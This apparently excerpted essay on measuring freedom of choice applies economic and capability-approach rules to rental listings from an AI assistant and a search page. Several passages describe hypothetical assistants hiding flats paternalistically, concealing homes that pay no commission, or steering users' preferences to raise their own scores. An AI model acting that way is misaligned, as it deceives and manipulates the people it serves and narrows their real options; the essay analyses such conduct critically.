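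Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, require less information, only an ordering of pairs from most to least dissimilar. Biologists would probably agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon do, but not that they differ exactly twice as much. Bervoets and Gravel rank each set by its most dissimilar pair. In their example, walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel between two cities, so a traveller who can do only those two has as diverse a set as one who can also cycle or drive. They call this counterintuitive and suggest breaking ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pairs, and so on.

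Van Hees shows that some natural ways of using all of the differences lead to contradictions, although using them all would seem better. One example uses holidays in Greece that last one, two, three or four weeks, and measures how far a new option is from a set by its distance to the nearest member. Two requirements seem reasonable. If two sets tie and the same new option is added to both, the set it is further from should come out ahead. If one set is already ahead, and the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set, that set should stay ahead.

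The set containing only a one-week holiday ties with the set containing only a four-week holiday. If we add a three-week holiday to both, it is two weeks away from the option in the first set and one week away from the option in the second, so {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}. If we then add a two-week holiday, it is one week from the nearest member of each set, so the order doesn't change and {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. But if we add the two-week holiday before the three-week one, the same reasoning gives {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}. No ranking can therefore satisfy both requirements. Measuring the distance to the furthest member also leads to a contradiction.

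Bossert and colleagues avoid the contradiction by limiting when independence applies. Their procedure finds the option with the closest neighbour, records the distance between them, removes that option and repeats until one is left. If several options tie, it compares their next closest neighbours. The score is the sum of the recorded distances, so a near-duplicate adds much less than an unusual option. But the sum makes sense only if someone can say that one pair is twice as different as another, and Bervoets and Gravel doubted that anyone could make that kind of judgement.

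### Options nobody would miss

An option can be very different from the rest and still be worthless. If a site adds a flat with no roof, both the number and the diversity of its options go up. Gustafsson's *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* treats this as a problem for anyone who values choice for its own sake, because an option that every rational person would rank below the existing ones shouldn't make the choice more valuable.

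Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, count only options that someone would miss. They call an option essential to a set if removing it would reduce the freedom the set offers. To compare two lists, the evaluator pools them, finds the essential options in the pool, and counts how many each list has:

A ≽ B if and only if |E(A ∪ B) ∩ A| ≥ |E(A ∪ B) ∩ B|

Here E(A ∪ B) is the set of essential options in the pool, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". If every option is essential, this is the same as simple counting.

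The rule doesn't define which options are essential, so someone has to decide. One approach is to collect the preferences that the person, or any reasonable person, might have, and to call an option essential if it ranks first under at least one of them. The evaluator could get these preferences from a survey of users. An option that ranks second under every preference then adds nothing to the score, which seems harsh when the best option may become unavailable.

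The rule can also rank lists in a cycle. Suppose a flat x is so good that nobody would want y, z or w if they could have it, though some people would still prefer u or v. {y, z, w} beats {u, v} by three essential options to two, and {u, v} beats {x} by two to one. But {x} beats {y, z, w} by one to nil, because y, z and w are inessential when pooled with x. An evaluator who compared three rental sites this way might find that each lost to one of the others. The evaluator could avoid the cycle by finding the essential options once, in the whole catalogue, and counting how many each site shows, but a site that showed none of them would then score zero however many homes it listed.

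### Options the person knows too little about

All the rules so far assume that the person can tell what the options are. Arlegi and Dimitrov (2005), in *On freedom, lack of information and the preference for easy choices*, separate known options from unknown ones. An option is known if the person has the information that matters for judging it. For example, a job candidate is unknown to an employer who knows all about their private life but nothing about their skills.

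Arlegi and Dimitrov derive four rules from slightly different axioms:

- Count the known options and ignore the rest.
- Count the known options, and break ties in favour of the set with fewer unknown ones.
- Prefer the set with fewer unknown options, and break ties by counting the known ones.
- Subtract the number of unknown options from the number of known ones.

Under the last three, an extra option can make a set worse because it makes the decision harder. If avoiding unknowns takes priority, a list with one familiar flat oddly ranks above a list with fifty familiar flats and one unknown flat. For most purposes, counting only the known options looks more sensible, since a renter can usually skip a listing with no details.

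People can skip an unwanted option only if they do the choosing. Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, describe a diner who has never eaten monkfish. Having monkfish on the menu does no harm if the diner orders, but the diner may be better off without it if the dish is picked at random with unknown odds. Software that buys things for people doesn't pick at random, but a user who can't predict its choices is in a somewhat similar position and might reasonably want it to have fewer unfamiliar items to choose from.

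To apply these rules, an evaluator needs a record of what each user knows. The evaluator can ask users directly, or check whether each listing gives the facts that users say they need. The second method takes less work, but it doesn't detect when users see the facts and don't understand them.

### Choice overload

A more familiar challenge to strict monotonicity is that people may choose worse, or not at all, when they have more options. The best-known evidence is from Iyengar and Lepper's *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000). They set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop and displayed either 24 jams or 6. The large display attracted more people: 145 of the 242 shoppers who passed it stopped (60%), compared with 104 of 260 for the small one (40%). But only 4 of the 145 bought a jar (3%), compared with 31 of the 104 (30%). Even as a share of everyone who walked past, about 12%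 bought jam after the small display and under 2% after the large one.

Later experiments gave very mixed results. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. On average, a larger set had essentially no effect (0.02 standard deviations in the direction of overload, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12), though people who already had clear preferences tended to do better with more options.

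Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 participants and tried to explain the variation. They found that overload was more likely under four conditions:

- The options are hard to compare, for instance because none is clearly best.
- The task is difficult, for instance because time is short or each option has many attributes.
- People are unsure what they want.
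- People want to decide with little effort, as opposed to just browsing.

After taking these conditions into account, they did find a significant overall effect. The two meta-analyses are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because we would expect an average near zero if large sets help some people and hinder others. Someone with a week to find a flat in an unfamiliar city meets most of the conditions for overload, while someone reordering their usual coffee meets almost none. Software agents can also do worse with longer lists of results, but not necessarily for the same reasons.

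None of this shows that removing options gives people more freedom. Shoppers in the jam experiment had to fetch their jar from the shop's ordinary shelves, which carried the full range whichever display they had seen. The small display changed only which jams they noticed and tasted. In the terms used for the renter, it shortened the presented set but left the feasible set unchanged. An assistant that shows six flats and an easy way to see the others does the same, but the experiment doesn't justify showing six flats with no sign that others exist.

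A burdensome display is also easier to fix than a missing listing. The site can sort the list, group similar homes or start with a short selection, and a renter who is tired of scrolling can stop. A renter can do very little about a flat that never appears. Gekker and Piggins make the related point that monotonicity is reasonable for measuring how much choice a set offers, even though people may value a larger set less.

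If a site's list is so long that people give up, they get no benefit from the options on it, and it would be wrong to give the site full marks. It is better to report both the number of options a person could get and the number they actually considered, so that a high score on one doesn't hide a low score on the other.

### Scoring the two lists of flats

The rules rank the renter's two lists differently. Where a rule needs preferences or a scale, the table uses the renter's quality scores from the original example. The sum of distances uses assumed distances of 1 between studios in the tower, 5 between a studio and the shared house, and 8 between the suburban flat and any other option. The last row assumes that the search page gives no rent for s3, s4 and s5.

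| Rule | What someone has to supply | List A (assistant) | List B (search page) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count | A definition of one option, from the evaluator | 3 | 6 |
| Kinds of home | A yes-or-no similarity judgement for each pair, from the evaluator or an independent panel | 3 | 2 |
| Basteck and Lojkine's index | Every preference the renter might have, from a survey or a model | 3 | 4 |
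| Range, on price alone | A scale for the attribute, from the listings | 6 | 2 |
| Sum of distances | A numerical difference for each pair, from experts or a model | 13 | 12 |
| Essential options | Every preference the renter might have, from a survey or a model | 2 | 2 |
| Known minus unknown | What the renter knows about each home, from the renter or the listings | 3 | 0 |

B scores higher on a simple count, 6 to 3, and A scores higher on kinds of home, 3 to 2. The second result depends on treating a studio and a room in a shared house as different kinds. An evaluator who grouped both as "homes for one person" would get a tie at 2.

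Basteck and Lojkine's index counts s3, s4 and s5 as one option, since their scores are identical whatever the renter cares about, but counts s1 and s2 separately because s2 is one point better on commute. The index gives that difference as much weight as the difference between a studio and a suburban flat. The essential-options rule ends in a tie because h is best on price, s2 on commute and t on space, and each list has two of the three.

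A beats B by only 13 to 12 on the sum of distances, so a small change can reverse the result. B scores 1 for each of four studios and 8 for the gap between the last studio and the suburban flat, while A scores 5 and 8. If the studios differed from each other by 1.5 instead of 1, B would win by 14 to 13. On range, A is ahead on price, B is ahead on commute (7 to 6), and the two tie on space.

Bervoets and Gravel's rule isn't in the table because it ranks sets without giving them a number. If the suburban flat differs more from the shared house than from a studio, A ranks higher. If it differs more from the studios, and equally from all five, the two lists tie. The rule's tie-break then ranks B higher because B has five pairs of a studio and the suburban flat and A has only one, so the result depends on the duplicates that the rule was supposed to discount.

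## Scoring a set by what people might prefer

A renter will live in only one home, however many they can choose from. Economists therefore tend to value a set of options by its best one, which Foster calls the indirect utility rule. Under this rule, set A ranks at least as high as set B if the person likes the best option in A at least as much as the best option in B. Unlike simply counting options, the rule requires the person's preferences as an input.

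### Valuing a set by its best option

The renter's two lists compare as follows, using the quality scores from the original example.

| What matters most to the renter | Best home on list A (assistant) | Best home on list B (search page) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | h, 9 | s1 or s2, 5 |
| Commute | s1, 8 | s2, 9 |
| Space | t, 9 | t, 9 |

List A ranks higher for a renter who cares most about price, list B ranks higher for a commuter, and the lists tie for someone who wants space. Studios s3, s4 and s5 don't change the ranking for any of these renters.

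The rule assumes that the person sees the whole set and chooses from it. Foster points out that if an enemy chose instead, only the worst option would matter. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) gives the example of a person who prefers option x to option y. Having both is as good as having x alone if the person chooses and cares only about the outcome, but worse if a lottery chooses.

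Sen's objection to valuing budget sets by the chosen bundle applies here too. If the assistant deleted every home except t, the list would still score 9 for the renter who wants space. But Foster thinks giving weight to unchosen options looks ad hoc unless someone can explain how they benefit the person. One explanation is that people may be uncertain about what they will want, as in Jill's case.

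### Preferring to keep options open

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set now and an option from it later. Ahn and Sarver give the example of a diner who isn't sure whether they will want salad or steak, and so prefers a menu with both to a menu with only one of them. The indirect utility rule can't explain this preference because it relies on the axiom that if set A is at least as good as set B, adding all of B's options to A makes no difference (Ryan 2012, *Freedom of Opportunity*). Kreps dropped that axiom, kept the requirement that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, and showed when a person's choices between sets look like those of someone "uncertain about future tastes".

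*On Preference and Freedom* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1998) uses the preferences that a reasonable person might have. *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2012) describes the 1998 paper's rule as counting the options in a set that would come first under at least one reasonable preference. The rule is close to the essential-options rule, except that it judges each list separately instead of pooling them.

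Suppose the reasonable preferences are the three in the table. Every home on A comes first for some renter, so A scores three. B also scores three, because t and s2 each come first for some renter and s1 ties with s2 for first on price. A and B get the same score even though the best home for a price-minded renter scores 9 on A and only 5 on B.

### Effective freedom

Foster's own proposal is to compare the best options under each possible preference separately. A offers at least as much effective freedom as B if its best option is at least as good whichever preference the person turns out to have. It offers more if its best option is also strictly better under at least one of them. For possible preferences numbered 1 to m:

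A ≽ B if and only if uⱼ(A) ≥ uⱼ(B) for every j from 1 to m

Here uⱼ(A) is the utility of the best option in A under preference j, and the best option can differ from one preference to the next. Foster imagines Kamala, who likes Bollywood films and is sometimes in the mood for dancing and sometimes for fights. When she wants dancing, she ranks four films in the order w, x, y, z, and when she wants fights, she ranks them in the opposite order. Although she doesn't prefer any film to another in both moods, the set {w, z} offers more effective freedom than {x, y} because it has her favourite film for each mood.

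How much the rule can rank depends on how many preferences the evaluator allows.

| Preferences the renter might have | Which list offers more effective freedom |
|---|---|
| Price | A |
| Space | Tie |
| Price or space | A |
| Commute or space | B |
| Price, commute or space | No ranking |
| Every possible ordering of the seven homes | No ranking |

If only one preference is possible, effective freedom matches the indirect utility rule and can rank any two sets. When every logically possible preference is allowed, any home might be someone's favourite, so A can rank at least as high as B only if A includes every home on B, a rule called set inclusion. Between these extremes, allowing another preference can break a tie or block a ranking, but it can't reverse a ranking.

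With the three preferences in the example, a one-point difference for commuters prevents a ranking, even though A is four points better for price-minded renters. This caution is useful if the evaluator wants to claim that nobody is worse off, but less so for choosing between two services, since most real services will be better for some people and worse for others.

Foster also gives a way to rank every pair. For each list, the evaluator counts the homes in the whole catalogue that the list can match or beat under every preference being considered. A covers all seven homes except s2, and B covers all except h, so each scores six. The method gives the same ranking as indirect utility when only one preference is considered. If all possible preferences are considered, a list covers only the homes on it, so the method just counts those homes, which is the rule that follows from Pattanaik and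 Xu's 1990 axioms. One weakness is that the method treats A's and B's omissions as equal, even though a commuter loses one point without s2 and a price-minded renter loses four without h.

### Weighting preferences by probability

In 1995 the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a measure that takes the size of such differences into account. Foster reports that Arrow agreed that freedom had to rest on several possible preferences, but thought a useful measure must be able to rank every pair of sets. Arrow gives each preference a probability, p₁ to pₘ, and averages the best scores:

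U(A) = p₁u₁(A) + p₂u₂(A) + … + pₘuₘ(A)

If price, commute and space are equally likely to matter most, A scores (9 + 8 + 9) ÷ 3 = 8.67 and B scores (5 + 9 + 9) ÷ 3 = 7.67. The probabilities can describe one renter's uncertainty or the mix of tastes among many renters. In the second case, some renters can do badly even when the average is high.

The result depends on the weights, but often not very much. A's lead equals the probability that price matters most, multiplied by four, minus the probability that commute does, so B scores higher only if commute is more than four times as likely as price to matter most. If a survey found that at least a fifth of renters put price first, A could not fall behind, because at most four-fifths could put commute first. Reporting this threshold gives readers more information than reporting only the scores of 8.67 and 7.67. Foster shows that an Arrow ranking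 holds for every possible set of weights exactly when effective freedom gives the same ranking. An evaluator can therefore take a middle course between the two methods by checking whether a ranking holds across a range of plausible weights.

Arrow's measure also requires scores that are comparable across preferences. If one point on commute were worth as much as five points on price or space, B would score higher if the preferences were equally likely. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) explains that standard models of flexibility can't separate what people might want from how likely they think they are to want it. This is because Sadowski and others write Kreps's result as a similar weighted sum, so doubling the utilities under one preference and halving its weight leaves every choice between sets unchanged. Ahn and Sarver show that an analyst can identify the probabilities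 by combining people's choices between sets with their later choices from those sets. For housing, this would mean recording which letting sites renters sign up to as well as which homes they take.

So far the renter has learned what matters most before choosing a home. Suppose instead that they must sign a lease before they know where their new job will be. They need one home that does reasonably well in every case. On A this is the shared house, which averages 6 across the three preferences, and on B it is s2, which averages 5.67. Being able to wait is therefore worth 2.67 points with A and 2 points with B. A service that hurries people into a decision can make a good list much less valuable to them, even if it removes no homes from the list.

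Sen suggested a stricter ranking for people who must commit before they know what they want. Set A ranks at least as high as set B only if one option in A is at least as good as every option in B under every possible preference. Neither of the renter's lists meets this condition. The usual effective freedom ranking is more suitable if people can wait until they know.

### Giving credit to the remaining options

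B would keep its score of 7.67 if the search page dropped every studio except s2. That score seems too high for the reduced page, because another renter might take s2 first. With the full page, a commuter using B could still get a score of 8 from s1 if s2 were taken, whereas a commuter using A would drop from 8 to 5 if s1 were taken.

Several rules give some credit to the options below the best one. Each rule uses one known preference, and the table shows which list it ranks higher. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu proposed four of these rules in 1994, Sen proposed the matching rule in 1991, and Potoms and Lauwers proposed the last.

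| Rule | Price | Commute | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the best options, then break ties by the number of options | A | B | B |
| Compare the number of options, then break ties by the best option | B | B | B |
| Rank a list higher only if it does at least as well on both and better on one | No ranking | B | B |
| Compare the best options, then the second best, and so on | A | B | A |
| Match each option on one list with a different, equally good or better option on the other | No ranking | B | No ranking |
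| Compare the best options, then break ties by how many options are equally best | A | B | Tie |

The rules give the same result for the commuter, who has a better first choice and better alternatives on B. Their results differ most for the renter who wants space, even though this renter would take t from either list. The difference comes entirely from how much they value homes the renter wouldn't choose, and the rules themselves provide no reason to prefer one answer.

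The rules that can leave two sets unranked don't do so very often. Foster estimates that, with five options in strict order of preference, the rule requiring agreement on quality and number leaves about 10% of comparisons unranked, and Sen's matching rule about 15%.

*Ranking opportunity sets, averaging versus preference for freedom* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2013) also examines rules under which adding inferior options makes a set worse. These rules could suit people who are easily tempted or overwhelmed by too many choices, but an intermediary would score higher under them for hiding homes that some other renter might want.

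### The compromise method

Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, combine the quality and diversity of options in a single number. They give each option a score on several dimensions of welfare, such as nourishment and mobility. A set covers any combination of scores that at least one of its options matches or beats on every dimension. The method adds up the value of everything the set covers:

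Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(x)) dx, taken over every combination x that A covers

The function v gives the person's value for a combination, and φ adjusts how much high values count compared with low ones. Fayard and colleagues prove that the measure satisfies five axioms:

- Adding an option that another option matches or beats on every dimension changes nothing.
- Covering more never lowers the score, and covering a noticeably larger region raises it.
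- Between any two scores, there is an intermediate set for every score in the range.
- Changing the units of a dimension doesn't change the ranking.
- The score lies between two extremes, one based on the set's best option and the other on the lowest value the set fails to cover completely.

In their worked example, each option is scored on two dimensions, and its value is the sum of the two scores. The sets are labelled P, Q and R here to avoid confusion with the renter's lists.

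| Set | Options | Best total | Lowest total not fully covered | φ = √v | φ = v | φ = v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (10, 3) | 13 | 3 | 74.0 | 195 | 1,540 |
| Q | Eight options from (1, 8) to (8, 1), each with a total of 9 | 9 | 8 | 84.0 | 204 | 1,302 |
| R | (2, 10) and (5, 5) | 12 | 5 | 83.5 | 210 | 1,476 |

For P with φ = v, the method adds up the totals over a rectangle 10 wide and 3 high. The rectangle has an area of 30 and an average total of 6.5, which gives 195. (For Q, the paper's text gives the lowest total not fully covered as 7, but its later calculations use 8.)

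Which set ranks first depends on the choice of φ. Squaring the values favours P, which has the best single option, while taking square roots favours Q, which has the most even spread. This flexibility is useful only if someone can find out which φ a person would accept, and Fayard and colleagues leave that to future work. Without a way to find out, an evaluator could pick φ after seeing the results.

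For the renter's lists, suppose price, commute and space are the three dimensions and v is their total. With φ = v, A scores about 2,363 and B about 1,454. The duplicate studios add nothing, because s2 matches or beats them on all three dimensions. However, the score also counts combinations of price, commute and space that no actual home has. The method can also be slow, because the general procedure goes through every group that can be formed from the options no other option beats. With 20 such options, there are more than a million groups. For two dimensions, there is a much faster procedure.

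### The log-sum

Economists who study demand usually assume that their scores miss something. A renter might like one studio's wallpaper or dislike another's landlord for reasons no survey records. A common model, the logit, adds an independent random amount to each option's utility, drawn from a bell-like distribution with a longer tail on the right. The expected utility of the best option is then:

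ln(e^u₁ + e^u₂ + … + e^uₙ) + a constant

This is the log-sum. The constant is the same for every set, so it drops out of comparisons. If the evaluator also knows how much utility a pound gives the person, they can divide the difference between two sets' log-sums by that amount to get the difference in consumer surplus, in pounds. The log-sum is a version of Arrow's measure in which each possible draw of the random amounts is one possible preference.

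For the commuter, the homes on B have utilities of 8, 9, 7, 7, 7 and 2, giving a log-sum of 9.57. Those on A have utilities of 8, 2 and 5, giving 8.05. B's log-sum is 0.57 higher than the utility of its best home because an unrecorded detail might make the renter prefer one of the others. A's is only 0.05 higher because its other homes are far worse for a commuter. The model predicts that 56% of commuters using B would choose s2, 21% would choose s1, and about 8% would choose each of the other three studios.

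Averaged over the three equally likely concerns, A scores 8.69 and B scores 8.25. A's lead is less than half what it was under Arrow's measure without noise, largely because B has more studios. The logit gives each studio its own random amount, which treats the renter's feelings about one studio in the tower as unrelated to their feelings about the next. Five identical studios would score ln 5, or 1.61, more than one. A site could therefore raise its log-sum by listing near-duplicates, much as it could raise a simple count. Models that let similar options share part of their random amount, such as the nested logit, reduce this problem, but someone has to group the options.

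The amount of noise matters too. Doubling it would increase B's lead for the commuter from 1.52 to 2.53. Researchers can estimate the noise from choices, but the estimate may be wrong if they don't know which options people saw.

### When nobody knows what people considered

*Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) shows that economists can sometimes value a change without knowing which options people considered. The paper measures a loss by the compensation a person would need to be as well off as before. If prices change but each person still considers the same options, the distribution of this compensation depends only on how demand responds to prices and income. The formula is the same whether people considered every option or only a few.

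Suppose a renter never considers shared houses. An economist could also describe this renter as considering shared houses but disliking them too much to ever choose one. Both descriptions predict the same choices and the same compensation when rents change, so the economist doesn't have to decide between them.

An appendix extends the result to adding and removing options. Suppose a site plans to drop all its shared houses, which 10% of its users would otherwise choose. If 4% would still choose a shared house when anyone who chose something else received £50 a month, those 4% need more than £50 a month to make up for losing the option. Another 6% need £50 or less, and the other 90% lose nothing. Repeating the calculation with different amounts gives the distribution of losses. For an addition, the share of people willing to pay at least £50 a month for access to shared houses is the share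 who would choose one if its monthly rent were £50 higher.

Scoring a set this way takes much more information than a log of clicks provides. The economist must know what people would choose at prices they may never have faced. To value an added option, the economist needs to know demand after it becomes available, because earlier choices can't show how much people would like something they couldn't consider. If a site adds some options and removes others at the same time, the economist needs to know what demand would be with both groups available together, which they may never be.

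The result applies when a platform adds or withdraws a known list of options for everyone and people continue to consider the remaining options as before. Bhattacharya and Martin warn that it may not apply to changes that differ from person to person. These conditions exclude much of what a personalised recommender does, since it can give each user a different set and change which of the remaining options they notice.

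Treating an overlooked option as an unwanted one is also a problem. If a renter never considered shared houses because the site always put them on page nine, the method scores their removal as no loss to that renter. That is correct as a comparison with the old site, but it doesn't show what the renter would gain from a site that put them on page one. An evaluator could find out by showing shared houses prominently to some renters and recording what they choose.

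When consideration sets shrink as prices rise, for instance because shoppers filter by price, Bhattacharya and Martin can only give bounds. In one of their examples, a free product starts to cost £10. Nine in ten people still consider it and buy it, and each needs £10 in compensation. The remaining tenth stop considering it as soon as it has a price, and each needs compensation equal to what the product was worth to them. If it was worth £20, the average loss is £11, and if it was worth £2,000, the average loss is £209. Sales would be identical in both cases, so sales data alone can't distinguish them. The logit avoids this uncertainty only by assuming a particular distribution of tastes, under which the share of people choosing an option determines the loss from removing it.

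### Who supplies the preferences

The user is the obvious source of the preferences for scoring a set, but people don't always know what they will want. Ahn and Sarver's model allows for people who completely overlook some of the tastes they later have. A survey of many users could reveal concerns that one user had forgotten, such as noise or a landlord's attitude to pets. Asking what a reasonable person might want protects users from a narrow survey, although whoever decides what is reasonable can exclude unusual tastes. The intermediary may have the most data, but it shouldn't supply the preferences for its own evaluation, because it could leave out preferences it serves badly.

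Foster's measure doesn't depend on what determines the person's final preference, which could be chance, the person, or the person's mother. Foster treats this as part of the process aspect of freedom and leaves it out of the measure of opportunity. This separation is awkward for an intermediary because the same software may both select the options and influence what people want.

Suppose the search page plays down rent until half its users put commute first, half put space first, and none put price first. Under Arrow's measure, B's score rises from 7.67 to 9, while A's falls from 8.67 to 8.5. The search page now ranks higher, though it has added no homes. It could get a perfect score by persuading users that they want only what it already lists.

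Evaluators can reduce this problem by measuring preferences before people use the service, or by asking similar people who don't use it. But some changes in taste are good reasons to use an intermediary. A renter who had never thought of sharing might try it and be glad, and a measure that used only the renter's old preferences would miss that benefit. Reporting scores under both the earlier and later preferences is therefore better. Effective freedom can also include both sets of preferences at once. If one list still ranks higher, the ranking doesn't depend on which preferences the evaluator trusts. In the example, B ranks higher once nobody cares most about price, but neither list ranks higher when the earlier concern with price is included.

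The economist Robert Sugden goes further, arguing that even considered preferences cannot serve as a standard of value when people lack stable and coherent ones. He proposes using considered judgements about opportunity instead. Set inclusion is one measure of opportunity that needs no preferences, but it would show only that A lacks four of B's studios and B lacks the shared house.

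## Checking whether people can use the options they are shown

The scoring rules so far give a home the same credit for any renter who likes it and could obtain it. But two renters with the same tastes and budget may be able to use different parts of the same list. A renter who uses a wheelchair can't live on the fourth floor of a building with no lift. Someone who reads little English may not get through the application, someone with two jobs may never be free for a viewing, and a landlord may turn another renter away because of their race. A list can therefore fail some renters even when an AI adviser shows everyone the same one, and advisers can also treat groups unequally.

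Sen's capability approach judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as getting to work on time, and a capability is the real freedom to achieve it. *Open, to What End?* (2026), which applies the approach to web search, describes a sequence from commodity to capability, functioning and well-being. Whether a commodity gives someone a capability depends on conversion factors, the circumstances that determine what a person can do with it. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) divides these into personal factors (such as reading skills), social factors (such as discrimination) and environmental factors (such as climate). For example, a bicycle is far more useful in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, than in a desert.

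Sen used this idea in 1979 to criticise the philosopher John Rawls, who measured justice by people's shares of resources, including rights and opportunities as well as money. In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) argues that the same criticism applies to machine learning fairness measures that resemble measures of resources. A site that shows every renter the same ten homes treats them equally by such a measure, even if one renter can use all ten and another can use only two.

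### A model of what a person can do

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn these ideas into a formal model of how AI affects people. A person's freedom, Q, is the set of all the lives they could lead, where each life b is a list of functionings:

Q = {b : b = f(x; s, c) for some x in X and some f in F}

The person chooses resources x from the set X and a way of using them, f, from the set F. At that moment they can't choose their own characteristics, c, or the social conditions around them, s. In the model's sense, an AI system interacts with someone if it changes X, c or s.

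| Term | Meaning | How an AI system could change it |
|---|---|---|
| X | Resources within reach, including information | An assistant finds a home the renter had missed, or leaves one out |
| c | Personal characteristics, such as health and skills | A language tutor improves the renter's English |
| s | Social conditions, such as transport and norms | Landlords start to expect every applicant to use one app |

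Some of the lives in Q may be very bad. London and Heidari therefore define real freedom, Q\*, as the lives that also reach a minimum level of every basic capability:

Q\* = {b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ(c)}

Here r(b) rates a life on each basic capability, and θ(c) gives the minimum levels. These minimums can depend on the person's characteristics, because a severe disability may put some levels out of reach. The basic capabilities come from a list of ten by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which includes bodily health, practical reason and affiliation with other people.

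The function v rates each life separately on each of a person's own goals, so nobody has to combine family life and career into a single number. The set M contains the best lives in Q, meaning those for which no other life in Q is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

London and Heidari then give two conditions that any morally permissible interaction must meet:

1. If Q\* contained at least one life before the interaction, it must still contain one afterwards.
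2. For every life in M before the interaction, the person must afterwards have one that is at least as good on every goal.

### A longer list for a renter without a car

Suppose a rental site replaces its search page, which shows four homes, with an assistant that shows six. A renter cares about space and a short journey to work, and a home is acceptable only if the renter can get to work within an hour.

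| Home | Shown by | Space, out of 10 | Minutes to work by car | Minutes to work without a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studio in the centre | Both | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| Flat by the tram | Search page | 6 | 20 | 35 |
| House near the station | Search page | 7 | 25 | 50 |
| House on the ring road | Both | 7 | 20 | 110 |
| Four new houses outside town, each | Assistant | 9 | 20 | 120 |

The number of usable homes rises from four to six for a renter with a car but falls from three to one for a renter without one, even though the list is longer.

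The change meets the first condition for both renters, since the studio is still there. It fails the second for the renter without a car, because nothing on the assistant's list has both as much space and as short a journey as the flat by the tram, or as the house near the station. The renter with a car loses nothing, because the house on the ring road was already at least as good as both missing homes.

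The effective freedom rule could miss this loss. If the only preferences considered were one for space and one for a short journey, the assistant's list would rank higher even for the renter without a car, because it has the roomiest homes and still includes the studio, which has the shortest journey. But the renter can live in only one of these homes. London and Heidari's second condition detects the problem because it requires a single home to match the old one on both goals.

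A 45-minute bus from the ring road and the new houses would help this renter by changing s, making all six homes usable. Membership of a car-sharing club would change X, and driving lessons would change c. London and Heidari treat the choice between such remedies as an ethical question. Here it would be much simpler for the assistant to ask how the renter travels and put the two missing homes back.

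To discover the loss, an evaluator would need a record of journey times and whether each renter drives, as well as the listings. London and Heidari don't intend their conditions as a formula for automated compliance checks, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if anyone uses them that way.

### Benefit, assistance and moral failure

London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only lets someone do something new that may not matter much to them, such as playing music by voice instead of picking up a phone. A meaningful benefit, which they also call assistance, must improve the person's real freedom or the set of best lives available to them. One example is generative AI that lets a small business owner build web pages they couldn't otherwise afford. A new set of lives is an improvement only if it matches every life in the old set and betters at least one.

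By this definition, the letting assistant helps the renter with a car. Judged on space alone, it also gives the other renter a weak benefit, even though it fails the second condition for them. London and Heidari leave the question of whether one person's gain can justify another's loss to theories of justice.

They also use the model to distinguish five moral failures. The examples here apply them to letting.

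| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Someone limits a person's choices for that person's own good, without sufficient reason | An assistant hides flats above bars because it expects the renter to dislike the noise |
| Coercion | Someone threatens to make a person worse off unless they comply | A site threatens to lock out renters who won't share private messages |
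| Deception | Someone controls what a person knows in order to steer their choice | A site hides homes that pay it no commission |
| Exploitation | Someone uses a person for material gain, for instance on unfair terms | A site charges homeless renters an excessive fee |
| Domination | Someone has enough power to get the choice they want, whatever the person values | The only site in town decides which renters go to which district |

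Paternalism can be justified if the person intervening knows what the other person would choose on reflection, the other person is missing a relevant fact, there is no way to tell them, and the intervention does not impose a burden greater than the risk it averts. Pulling a distracted friend off the wrong train can meet all four conditions. Hiding a noisy flat from a user almost never does, because the assistant could show the flat and mention the noise.

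An evaluator can't tell from option sets alone which failure has occurred. A site that hides three homes to protect renters leaves them with the same set as a site that hides those homes to earn more commission. To tell the two sites apart, the evaluator would need evidence of motive, such as contracts or ranking rules. The model also assumes that v is fixed, so it doesn't cover a site that changes what renters want.

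### What outcomes can and can't reveal

*Can capabilities be self-reported?* (Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues, 2013) says that most efforts to measure capabilities have used achieved functionings (what people actually do and are) as a proxy. But an outcome reveals little about the other options a person had, as the example of Gandhi and the famine victim shows.

Outcomes for a large group are more informative. If many drivers move to the new houses and no one without a car does, transport is a likely reason. But people who dislike living outside town may be less likely to buy a car, so the evaluator would still need to ask people without cars why they didn't move, or compare how many move before and after a new bus route opens.

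Good outcomes can also depend on things a survey doesn't record. Latif (2026), in *Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work*, surveyed 52 experienced freelancers in Kenya who found work through online platforms, and interviewed 20 of them. The freelancers gave fairly good ratings for safety, skill development and work-life balance, and poor ones for steady income, protection and having a say. The interviews showed that some of the good conditions depended on workers' own unpaid effort. Latif notes that a freelancer can report an adequate income and still be unable to refuse bad work or get through a period without contracts. The sample was small, and about four in five had a degree, so freelancers with fewer qualifications may well have less freedom to refuse bad work.

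Another approach combines several dimensions in an index. The Human Development Index, to which Sen contributed, covers health, education and income. Foster notes that the capability approach has also led to many multidimensional measures of poverty. These indices give a broader picture than income alone, but they mostly record achievements and resources, so they also have difficulty measuring the options people had but did not choose.

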